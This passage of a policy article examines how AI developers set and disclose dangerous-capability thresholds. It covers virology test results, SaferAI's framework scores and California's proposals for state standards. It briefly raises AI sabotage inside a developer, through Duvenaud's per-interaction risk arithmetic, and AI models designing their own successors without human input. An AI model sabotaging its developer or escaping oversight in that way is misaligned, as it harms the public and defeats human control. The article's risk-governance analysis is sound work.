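Each company also left out something that another included. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but it omitted the human scores that both of them gave. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were but not whether that was worrying. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores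 on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test. Still, a developer that used expert performance as its cutoff could not have cleared the model on these tests.

The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide an improvement. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that clears a new model if it is no more capable than the last one would have cleared o3 on the first format but probably not on the second. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report.

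These scores show what three of the more open companies reported in 2025. They leave out uplift trials and expert testing, which STREAM doesn't yet cover. Those methods provided much of the evidence for Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.

#### What later verdicts disclose

To judge how much a verdict depends on a cutoff, a reader needs to know the cutoff, when and why the developer set it, how uncertain the result is and, preferably, what the verdict would be at other cutoffs. Recent reports still vary widely in which of these details they include.

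Neither OpenAI's cybersecurity verdict on Astra nor Google's on Gemini 3 Pro used a numeric cutoff for the dangerous level, so neither company had a number to justify or vary. OpenAI did at least apply wording from April 2025, well before its verdict.

Anthropic disclosed more about its threshold for automated research, including a number, a date and a reason for the latest change. But in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it put the speed-up at "at least" 1.5. A lower bound can't support a rule-out claim, because it is as compatible with a speed-up of 3 as with one of 1.6. Readers could see that a cutoff of 1.5 would have changed the verdict, but not how close the verdict was to changing with a cutoff of 2. They had to wait for METR's separate assessment to see how the estimate changed under other assumptions.

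### How the frameworks score

Many of these gaps begin in the frameworks, before any testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

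Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, one of four areas. The last column below shows what a company would score if it matched the best company on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

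The companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have much less to copy on thresholds. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that risk analysis for AI may need methods researchers are still developing. The low scores on thresholds therefore seem to reflect a scientific problem as well as reluctance to commit.

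All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A stated tolerance would make it easier to see when a company later weakens its commitments. If a company had set a limit of 1% a year on the chance of a catastrophe and then raised a test cutoff, readers could ask whether it still met the limit. The assessment found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment when a company publishes no record of its changes.

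The scores measure written commitments, so a careless company could score well by promising a lot, while a careful one with a vague framework would score badly. The standard is also demanding, since other high-risk industries had decades to develop theirs. A score of 18% is therefore weak evidence about how safe a company is, but good evidence that outsiders can't predict its decisions from its framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so their current scores could be different.

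### Whether governments should set the thresholds

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would give companies less choice over safety standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

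Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no substantive standard currently applies to frontier models before release. California recently passed one law creating a voluntary system of government-approved auditors and another creating a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. New Californian laws usually take effect the following January, so a standard passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028.

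Governor Gavin Newsom argues for state standards on the grounds that companies shouldn't police themselves. Another reason for them is that the total risk depends on every developer. If ten companies each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%, even though each company could truthfully report that it had stayed within a cautious limit. A government can set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, which no single company can do. A common standard would also weaken the argument that a company has to relax its safeguards because a competitor has none, at least where the competitor is subject to the same law.

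Companies have better information, though, and tests go out of date quickly. If a legislature had adopted one of Anthropic's virology cutoffs, the average expert score, its test would soon have been unable to clear any leading model. Ziosi warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed. A California Assembly analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report on the same dilemma, including its warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk in time.

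A government threshold could be just as sensitive as a company's to the choice of baseline, index and models. If California capped AI-driven research at double the normal pace, the state would face the same arguments about those choices as Anthropic and METR. The main difference is that Anthropic would no longer write the threshold, interpret it and decide whether it had been met.

Governments could instead set the tolerated risk and leave developers to work out the test cutoffs. Duvenaud's sabotage example shows why this may work better than a single cutoff for everyone. To keep the yearly chance of sabotage under 1% at a company with 200,000 interactions a year, sabotage must succeed in fewer than about 1 in 20 million interactions. At a company with 20 million interactions a year, the limit is about 1 in 2 billion. A single cutoff would be far too lenient for the second company or needlessly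 strict for the first.

Regulators would then have to check how each company derived its cutoff from the risk limit. The EU's requirement that companies justify their tiers and disclose their margins is a first step. California has already defined the size of the harm, but to set a risk limit it would also have to decide the highest acceptable yearly chance of such an incident. Safety researchers can estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.
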